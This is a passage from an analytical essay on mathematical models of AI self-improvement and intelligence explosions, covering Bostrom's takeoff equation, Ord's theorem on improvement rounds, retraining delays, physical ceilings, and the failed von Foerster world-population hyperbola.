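| 1% | 10 days | 2.90 years |
| 10% | 3.3 months | 3.03 years |
| Twofold | 2 years | 4 years |
| Fourfold | 4 years | 5.3 years |
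| 1,024-fold | 20 years | 20.02 years |

The smooth equation is a good approximation when the gains are small, but it is badly wrong when they are large, because the slow early machines then have to do so much of the improvement work.

### How much faster each machine must be

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started from the world's stock of knowledge, W, and the speed of computers, V. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. In the case he considered most realistic, people keep working at that rate while computers contribute in proportion to their speed:

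dW/dt = 1 + V

Since V = e^W, speed grows at a rate of V × dW/dt, which gives dV/dt = V(1 + V). With time measured in units of 1/k, this is the same equation Bostrom used 15 years later in the 18-month example in *Superintelligence*.

Moravec soon decided that V = e^W was too optimistic. He had been thinking of independent inventions, such as a better sorting method, a simpler processor design and a denser circuit, each of which multiplies the benefit of the others. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of it may take more computing power. He then tried weaker assumptions. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge (V = W), growth is exponential. If speed rises with the square of knowledge (V = W²), perhaps because there are more computers as well as faster ones, the model again produces a singularity.

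Suppose each generation of machines takes the same amount of research, and the first takes two years. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the rounds last 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 years, and so on. A thousand generations take 15 years and a million take 29. The total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the rounds last 2, 0.5, 0.22 and 0.125 years, and so on, and infinitely many rounds would take a total of 3.3 years.

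The machines therefore don't have to double in speed every time. In Solomonoff's series, the hundredth machine is about 6 × 10²⁹ times as fast as the first. With Moravec's quadratic speed-up it is only 10,000 times as fast, and the series still finishes in a finite time. The minimum speed-up needed for the nth machine lies between n and n². A speed-up of n × log n is slightly too slow, while n × (log n)² is enough.

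*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) uses smooth equations to study the same boundary, between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that doesn't. If the growth rate is x raised to any power above 1, there is a singularity, which comes later as the power approaches 1. If the rate is x × (1 + log x), growth is faster than exponential but there is no singularity. Squaring the factor in brackets produces a singularity again.

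### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Ord's general test, which gave the dates for steeper and flatter recalcitrance curves, also works by adding up times. If f(A) is the rate of improvement when capability is A, the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A singularity requires this total to be finite and the rate to stay above zero all the way up.

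When f(A) = A², the total time is finite, at 1/A₀. When f(A) = A, the time to reach A rises with log A and has no limit. When f(A) = A × log A, the time rises with log(log A), which increases extremely slowly but also has no limit. Capability then grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. Multiplying this rate by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, and the pattern continues with further logarithms. Of these formulas, only A² has a singularity, but raising the last factor in any of the others to a power above 1 produces one.

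Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who helped popularize the term "singularity", thought A × log A was more plausible than a power of A above 1. Ord reports that Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

Growth without a singularity can be faster for years than growth with one. We compared Moravec's x × (1 + log x) with x^1.1, starting both at 1 and at the pace of an 18-month doubling. The first has no singularity and reaches 1,000 after 54 months. The second takes 130 months to reach 1,000 and becomes infinite after about 22 years. It overtakes the first only an instant before that, when the first has already reached a number with more than 9,500 digits.

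### Improvement in rounds

Ord thought A × log A would matter little if real feedback were smooth, because few functions fall in the gap between exponential and singular growth. The gap is much larger when improvement happens in rounds.

Ord compares repeated rounds of AI improvement to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The speaker's sound reaches the microphone, comes out louder, and reaches the microphone again. If they are 30 metres apart, each circuit takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are short enough for a smooth equation to describe them well. In AI development, a circuit may take months or years. Ord calls the time a circuit takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

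Suppose first that every round takes the same time. After n rounds, capability is Aₙ, and the next round adds f(Aₙ):

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If rounds of improvement can't be shorter than some minimum length, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is always finite, however fast f rises. If f(A) = A², the smooth equation would have a singularity, but the stepwise version grows as a double exponential. If f(A) = e^A, capability grows as a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller with every round.

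Now let the rounds vary in length, and call the time for the nth round Tₙ. Ord's theorem gives two conditions, and a singularity occurs if and only if both hold:

- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- Capability grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

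If the rounds' times add up to a finite total and capability has no upper limit, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and together they take capability past every finite level. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any date. If capability has an upper limit, even infinitely many rounds can't take it past that limit.

If the first round of improvement takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. Capability then reaches infinity within that year even if each round adds only one unit. The gains can even shrink to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because that sum has no limit. Reaching infinity in a finite time requires both that the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and that the gains do not.

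Ord explains this using the slope of a graph, which must become infinite within a finite time for a singularity to occur. A staircase can become steeper through higher steps or narrower ones, but its slope can become infinite only if the steps narrow towards zero width. A smooth equation doesn't show this distinction because it has no steps.

He also describes a smooth alternative, in which the rate of improvement depends on the level of capability one generation earlier. Here too, a fixed delay rules out a singularity, but one can occur if the delay shrinks fast enough.

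### Bostrom's model in three-month rounds

Applying this to the 18-month example requires a choice about what happens during a round. Suppose that one version of the system does research for three months, and the company then replaces it with a better version that includes all the improvements. Both effort and recalcitrance stay at their starting values until the replacement. The gain in a round is then three months multiplied by the growth rate at its beginning:

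new I = I + 3k × I × (1 + I)

Since k is 3.85 per cent a month, 3k is 0.1155. At the crossover, I = 1, so the first round adds 0.1155 × 1 × 2 = 0.23. The second adds 0.1155 × 1.23 × 2.23 = 0.32, which brings capability to 1.55. We calculated the later rounds the same way.

| Months since crossover | Capability in three-month rounds | Capability in Bostrom's smooth version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
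| 3 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 1.55 | 1.70 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| 12 | 2.70 | 3.85 |
| 15 | 3.85 | 8.17 |
| 18 | 6.0 | Infinite |
| 21 | 10.9 | – |
| 24 | 25.8 | – |
| 27 | 106 | – |
| 30 | 1,415 | – |

At 18 months, when the smooth version becomes infinite, the stepwise version has reached about 6. The stepwise version never becomes infinite, but it passes 1,000 at 30 months, a year later than in Bostrom's example, and reaches about 233,000 at 33 months.

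These figures also show why Ord distinguishes generation time from doubling time, which depends on how much each round adds as well as how long it takes. Between months 27 and 30, capability doubles about every 24 days on average. In the next round it doubles about every 12 days. The doubling time approaches zero, as in hyperbolic growth, even though each round still takes three months. A falling doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but growth can lead to a singularity only if the generation time falls too.

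Changing the length of the rounds makes a large difference to the dates.

| Length of each round | Capability at 18 months | First round to end above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No rounds (Bostrom) | Infinite | 17.97 months |
| 1 month | 12 | 23 months |
| 3 months | 6 | 30 months |
| 6 months | 4 | 42 months |
| 12 months | 1.9 | 60 months |

All of these are moderate takeoffs on Bostrom's scale, and none has a singularity.

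The result also depends on what we assumed about recalcitrance. A partly improved design might be easier to improve further even before anyone has trained the new system. If recalcitrance falls continuously during each three-month round, and the system's effort increases only when the round ends, capability is about 11 at 18 months and passes 1,000 at 24. The delay compared with Bostrom's version is then six months instead of twelve.

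Making each round shorter than the one before can restore the singularity. Under our original assumption, if the first round takes three months and each later one is 10 per cent shorter, infinitely many rounds fit into 30 months, and capability reaches infinity by then. If each is 20 per cent shorter, infinitely many rounds fit into 15 months, which meets the Zeno condition. The other condition fails because the later rounds leave so little time for research that capability approaches only about 5.

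### What sets the length of a round

The generation time depends on what the AI is improving. According to Ord, rewriting the program that organises a model's work takes seconds, redesigning the main phase of training takes months, and inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. Improving chip designs and factories also involves the lags described for the hardware loops.

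Choosing the shortest loop doesn't guarantee that capability will grow without limit. Suppose an AI system repeatedly rewrites the program that gives it instructions and tools, while the underlying model stays the same. It might complete a round every minute and make real gains at first. But that program accounts for only a small part of what makes the system good at research, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless other parts improve as well.

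For an AI company, the main delays are finding an improvement and training a new model that uses it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compared the three months of training with the one to two years between successive leading models. Research, including experiments to test ideas, therefore took up most of each round. Machine researchers could do the thinking faster, but an experiment that involves training a model takes as long as the training does.

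Forethought acknowledges that researchers can look for the next improvement while the current model is still training. Some improvements also need no retraining. A three-month training run therefore doesn't set a minimum time for every kind of progress. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main phase of training and the later phase in which models learn from problems with checkable answers.

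### Making training runs shorter

More efficient training lets a company train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable model in less time. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, give the example of a two-month training run that becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. They argue that if the company shortened every run a little, the length could approach zero. They conclude that retraining would probably delay a software explosion rather than prevent it.

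They also point out that training a model for three months is partly a business decision. A company weighs the benefit of finishing sooner against the price of computing power and the chance that it will soon get cheaper. If progress were very rapid, a model that took three months to train might be out of date before it was finished, so the company would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs.

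In a note it describes as rough, Forethought estimates how much retraining slows acceleration. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, a company also has to halve the length of its training runs, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. The pace therefore doubles after about every six doublings, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

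The extra doubling matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. In Jones's equation, with machines doing all the research, the pace doubles after 1/(λ − β) doublings of efficiency. The averages that Chan and colleagues used give about 2.6 doublings, so retraining would raise the number to 3.6, an increase of almost 40 per cent. The values from *GATE* give 12.5, which retraining would raise by only 8 per cent. In Forethought's most extreme case, the number rises from one to two.

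This reasoning assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought also used a spreadsheet to model what would happen if full automation arrived suddenly, while training still took 100 days and software was already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. In this scenario, half the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually training the model.

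| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | Months to infinity, no retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The more extreme rows also start at a faster pace. The explosion takes a little over three times as long if training runs start at 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if they start at 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become shorter or improvements that need no retraining are large.

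The spreadsheet reaches infinity partly because it sets no minimum length for a round of improvement. It assumes that the model trains continually and that every gain in training immediately makes it a better researcher. That is reasonable for estimating how much retraining slows the early stages, but it can't show whether the delay would prevent a singularity. Using efficiency gains to train faster also requires dividing the training work among enough chips at once. Forethought says that if this isn't possible, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

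Ord expects training time to stop falling eventually, which would end any approach to a singularity early. Eth and Davidson don't claim that a real company could shorten its training runs forever, so they disagree with Ord less than it seems. Even if there is a limit, cutting a run from three months to three days would make it 30 times shorter.

### The phases Ord expects

If the generation time does stop falling, what happens next depends on how much each round adds. If every round adds the same amount, growth becomes linear. If every round adds the same percentage, growth becomes exponential. Ord finds the second plausible and uses it to sketch how an intelligence explosion might unfold:

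1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and capability grows exponentially at a much faster, machine pace.
4. Capability approaches some upper limit and levels off.

A hyperbolic formula could fit the early part of the second phase well, but it would exaggerate how soon capability would reach very high levels, because the growth rate rises more and more slowly towards the end of that phase.

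Suppose each round raises capability by 50 per cent. If rounds take a year, capability doubles about every 20 months. If automation cuts rounds to a month, capability doubles about every seven weeks. With weekly rounds, it doubles every 12 days and grows a thousandfold in about four months. By our arithmetic, Ord's third phase could therefore contain most of an explosion even though its growth is only exponential.

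### What rising growth rates can show

Growth speeds up in the second phase of this process, but Ord warns against concluding from this that it is heading for a singularity. Suppose some measure of capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. In the standard models from economics, where the growth rate depends on a power of capability, this acceleration would mean hyperbolic growth. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

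Whether a singularity occurs depends on growth across all levels of capability, but any measurement covers only some of them. Slow growth over one range can be offset by faster growth later, and fast growth can stop. This weakens the test that *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* proposes, which is to plot the rate of progress against capability on logarithmic scales and look for a slope above 1. Ord would count such a slope as evidence for an explosion and a slope below 1 as evidence against it, but neither as proof. He also recommends looking at how the slope is changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

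A singularity is possible if the length of the nth round of improvement shrinks as 1/n^1.01 but not if it shrinks as 1/n, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell these apart.

### How much the missing singularity matters

Ord uses two processes to show how sharp his theorem is. The first has no singularity, even though each round multiplies capability, A, by 2^A, because the length of its rounds shrinks only as 1/n. The second has rounds that shrink as 1/n^1.01, and it reaches a singularity even though the nth round adds only 1/n to capability.

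We calculated how both processes would grow from a capability of 1 if the first round took one year. The process without a singularity reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 in its first three rounds and a 620-digit number in its fourth, just over two years after the start. The process with a singularity takes about 100 years to reach that number, and a year before it does, its capability is only about 460. The theorem classifies both processes correctly, but it doesn't show how much either would change within a human lifetime.

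Growth would also be alarmingly fast in Ord's own example of rising monthly rates, where capability follows the formula e^(0.05t²) and increases a thousandfold in just under a year. He says that the absence of a singularity would not make self-improving AI safe. If AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress at the human pace would happen every year.

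His result matters most for predicting dates. Anyone who fits a hyperbola to past progress to date the singularity is assuming that rounds will keep shrinking towards zero. In Bostrom's example, a fixed round of three months delays the thousandfold gain from 18 months to 30, and a fixed round of a year delays it to five years. A government estimating how long it has to respond would learn more from the length of each round and the gain it brings than from whether the formula has a vertical asymptote.

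Long rounds also make each jump in capability larger. In the three-month version of Bostrom's example, the company has time to test each system before its successor is ready. But the system that arrives at 30 months is 13 times as capable as the one before it, and the next is 165 times as capable as that. Ord counts large jumps between models among the dangers of self-improving AI, because people lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability.

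## Where hyperbolic growth stops

No machine can become infinitely capable, so growth that follows Bostrom's equation must eventually stop following it. In the 18-month example, the height of the capability ceiling has little effect on when the system reaches it. Capability reaches 100 times its crossover level after 17.7 months, and a million times that level about a minute before the 18 months are up. Raising the ceiling from 100 to a million times the crossover level therefore makes the final system 10,000 times as capable but delays it by only eight days.

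### How a ceiling enters the equation

Those dates assume that the system follows the formula right up to the ceiling and then stops. It would probably slow down on the way. The usual way to represent this comes from Pierre Verhulst, a nineteenth-century mathematician who studied populations with limited resources. He multiplied the growth rate by the fraction of the ceiling still unused:

dI/dt = kI(1 + I)(1 − I/M)

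M is the ceiling, expressed as a multiple of the crossover level. When I is one per cent of M, the system improves one per cent more slowly than in Bostrom's example. It improves half as fast when I is half of M, and it stops improving at the ceiling. The table shows the equation's results for different ceilings.

| Ceiling | Reaches the ceiling, if growth stops abruptly | Reaches 90% of it, if growth slows gradually | Fastest doubling time, if growth slows gradually |
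|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 months | 26.1 months | 13.5 months |
| 10 | 15.5 months | 24.3 months | 6 months |
| 100 | 17.7 months | 19.3 months | 3 weeks |
| 1,000 | 17.97 months | 18.2 months | 2 days |
| 1 million | 18.0 months | 18.0 months | 3 minutes |

The height of the ceiling and the way growth slows have little effect on the date if the ceiling is 1,000 or more. They have a large effect if the ceiling is 3, but in that case there is hardly any explosion. If growth slows gradually, percentage growth is fastest at the crossover and falls from then on.

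A low ceiling could even prevent the crossover. Suppose, as before, that a system's crossover capability is sixteen times the human baseline. If the ceiling were only ten times that baseline, the system would stop improving before it could match everyone else's effort. Anyone who cites ceilings as an argument against a fast or moderate takeoff therefore has to show that they are close.

### A limit on speed

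The three-minute doubling time in the last row is unrealistic. Davidson and colleagues ask how fast progress could ever become. Effective computing power had been growing about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold every three years. If it doubled every day, a thousandfold gain would take ten days instead of three years, which is about 100 times faster.

They think this pace is conceivable. Engineers can make and test some software improvements in a day. Fruit flies, which all have brains, can also double their numbers in about a day, so living things already double a kind of computing hardware that fast. They admit that a fly's brain can't run whatever software someone gives it, and that technical problems or regulation might keep the maximum speed much lower.

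Suppose capability in Bostrom's example could never double more than once a day. The limit would take effect at a capability of about 550, after 17.95 months, and growth would be exponential from then on. A trillionfold gain would still take only about 19 months in total. If the limit were one doubling a month, it would take effect at a capability of 17, and the trillionfold gain would take 52 months. A limit on speed, like a minimum length for each round of improvement, can therefore delay very high capability by years, which a high ceiling does not do.

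### How much room hardware has

Davidson and colleagues use estimates based on Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note that sets aside regulation and diminishing returns. Either could slow progress long before physical limits did.

| What improves | Room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Software | A trillionfold (10¹²), with a range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ |
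| Energy efficiency of chips, with current technology | 200-fold |
| Energy efficiency of chips, at the limit for ordinary computing | About 3 million-fold |
| Number of chips, using energy captured on Earth | 300,000-fold |
| Number of chips, using all the Sun's energy | A further billionfold |

The factor of 3 million comes from Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit of information. At this limit, a joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought assumes an arithmetic operation takes about ten erasures, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about the same factor between 1971 and 2014. Reversible computers might go further because they would avoid erasing information.

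Current chip technology would reach its limit much sooner. The figure of 200 comes from Epoch, and exceeding it would require a different technology.

Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. That share could grow 100-fold, to 10 to 30 per cent. Solar power on Earth could then increase the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two factors gives the 300,000 in the table. An explosion that lasted only months would have to rely mostly on existing power stations, so only the factor of 100 would apply, and even that would require a lot of new chips.

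Thorstad points to physical constraints on growth but doesn't estimate how far away they are. His example is the decline of Moore's law. As engineers pack more transistors into the same area, the chip needs more energy and becomes harder to cool. New factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across, small enough for quantum effects to start interfering. He expects every route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually. People may find ways around some of them, but he thinks growth will slow while they look, and perhaps afterwards too.

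This rules out infinite growth, which nobody defends, but is a weaker argument against an explosion. By Thorstad's own figures, transistor counts rose 33 million-fold in 50 years despite such obstacles. His point about delays is stronger, because a difficult search for a new chip technology could postpone the singularity by years, like the slow middle of Bostrom's jigsaw. A project improving mainly through software could avoid this delay, though it might run into others.

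### How much room software has

A computer of fixed size can run only a finite number of programs. One of them must be the best, so software on fixed hardware has a ceiling, and returns to research must fall as researchers approach it. Nobody knows how good the best program would be.

Forethought starts from the human brain, which uses about 10²⁴ operations to learn over a lifetime. It assumes that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ operations, each as useful as one in the brain. Software that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore need 100,000 times fewer operations. Forethought adds a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for improving on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and could learn from much better material, and because brains have biological constraints that software doesn't.

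The first factor is better supported, because brains exist. The calculation leaves out the evolution that produced them, but this affects how hard such efficient software would be to find, not whether it is possible. The second factor is mostly guesswork, as its millionfold range suggests. Davidson and colleagues even give two figures for software, 10¹² in their main text and 10¹³ in their summary.

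Thorstad doubts that so much room remains. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, and if these are already close to optimal, they can't get much faster. That may be true of some routines, but the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has recently been halving in less than a year, which would be surprising if AI software as a whole were near its ceiling. Even if Forethought's central estimate were a million times too high, the ceiling would be too far away to change Bostrom's date, provided that research effort rose in proportion to effective computing power.

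Training data could be another ceiling, but there is much less evidence about it. Forethought counts artificially generated data as part of software and gives no separate estimate for data. The supply of human writing would not limit AI systems that could generate all the useful data they needed, but if they needed new facts about the physical world, the speed of collecting those facts would limit them.

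Together, the estimates give a trillionfold improvement from software alone, 10¹⁸ with better chips as well, and 10²³ with more chips powered from Earth. These ceilings look much lower when measured by gains in ability. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective computing power has recently brought one jump in ability the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that basis, software could provide about four more such jumps, better chips about two, and more chips between two and five. With a trillionfold improvement, a company might run a trillion times as many AI researchers. If it used the whole improvement to make them more capable instead, each one might be only four jumps better.

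### When world population was due to become infinite

Growth can also leave a hyperbola far below any physical limit, as human population did. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome natural hazards more easily and grow faster in percentage terms. The equation that fitted their data best was

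dN/dt = a × N^2.01

where N is the number of people and a is a constant. This is almost the same as Bostrom's equation without the outsiders. Its solution is

N = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

The number of years left reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years.

The estimates typically differed from the curve by only about 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

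| Date | Population from the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| July 2026 | About 510 billion | 8.3 billion |

Thorstad gives the first two actual figures, and the third is a UN estimate from Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). By July 2026 the formula also required the population to double in about two months, much less time than a pregnancy takes.

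Population growth began to fall below the hyperbolic curve almost as soon as von Foerster's paper appeared. The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). But total population kept up with the formula for another three decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a paper called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the formula did better than many demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and population fell behind it only from about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still slightly ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

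The total population was slow to show the change because it had been growing faster than the formula required and was therefore ahead of it. The formula required growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 but 2.9 per cent by 1993. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the problem long before comparing totals. Likewise, if AI progress seemed to follow a hyperbola, the doubling times would probably show a departure well before the level of capability did.

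Population growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children. Kurier reports that the average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, and that the UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that stopping population growth would require roughly halving the birth rate. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and would need a deliberate control mechanism, or "peoplo-stat". The birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without a worldwide peoplo-stat.

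### What a good fit can't show

Von Foerster and his colleagues pointed out that, in time, they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. But they were also extrapolating from about 3 billion people to infinity. A hyperbola always has this problem, because nearly all its growth comes in the last small part of the period. Two thousand years of data on populations below 3 billion contained little information about how people would behave at 8 billion.

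They also calculated their margin of error as if the equation were right, so it covered only uncertainty about the equation's numbers. *End of the world in 2026?*, an interactive version of the model, shows that a singularity around 2100 also fits the population record reasonably well, with a slightly different exponent. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a ceiling to the equation and gets a reasonable fit too. Data from far below a ceiling can't reveal it. When the population is at one per cent of the ceiling, growth is only one per cent slower than it would otherwise be, and data that vary by 7 per cent would hide that difference.

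Population growth slowed and stopped being hyperbolic because better technology no longer led people to have more children. That is not a reason to expect the same of AI, because companies decide how many copies of an AI system to run, and they have a commercial reason to run as many as they can afford as long as extra copies are useful. But regulation, a lack of money or a shortage of chips could still stop gains in AI from producing more research.

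The failure of von Foerster's population hyperbola helps show how much confidence to place in a fitted curve. His data covered about 100 human generations and measured a number of people. Measurements of modern AI cover little more than a decade and use scales that researchers chose for convenience. A hyperbola that fitted AI progress equally well would therefore be weaker evidence than von Foerster's was.

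### Using power and bandwidth to rule out a singularity

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* looks for measurable limits that would make a singularity impossible regardless of the past trend. One is electrical power. By Landauer's limit, a data centre that uses 100 megawatts can't erase more than about 3 × 10²⁸ bits a second. Another is bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processors, since a faster processor doesn't speed up the work if it has to wait for data.

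In Bostrom's terms, the framework uses such limits to cap optimisation power. Like other bottlenecks on effort, this cap removes the singularity from his 18-month example, but it would not if recalcitrance fell as steeply as 1/I². Capping power therefore rules out a singularity only if something also limits how quickly improvement gets easier.

Power limits the number of operations a computer can perform, but better algorithms get more useful research out of each operation. The framework also assumes that the available energy limits useful effort even after these gains. This must be true eventually, because some program is the best possible one, but we can't determine how far away that point is by measuring power.

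The framework measures capability by how far a system's errors on a set of tests have fallen towards the lowest possible level, which causes another difficulty. If a system starts with four times the minimum error on every test, its score can rise by at most ln 4, or about 1.39 units. Capability on this scale can't become infinite, so proving that it stays finite wouldn't show how much research the system could do. A singularity is still possible under the framework's second definition, in which the rate of improvement becomes infinite at a finite level of capability.

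Even a valid proof might offer little reassurance, because Landauer's limit allows the same data centre to do about 3 million times as much computing as it does with current chips, and a ceiling that high barely changes the date in Bostrom's example. The framework also proposes much lower power caps set by operators or regulators, along with limits on data transfer and tests that a system must pass before development continues. A power cap could stop a company from adding chips, but not from improving the software on the chips it already had, where Forethought estimates there is room for a trillionfold gain.
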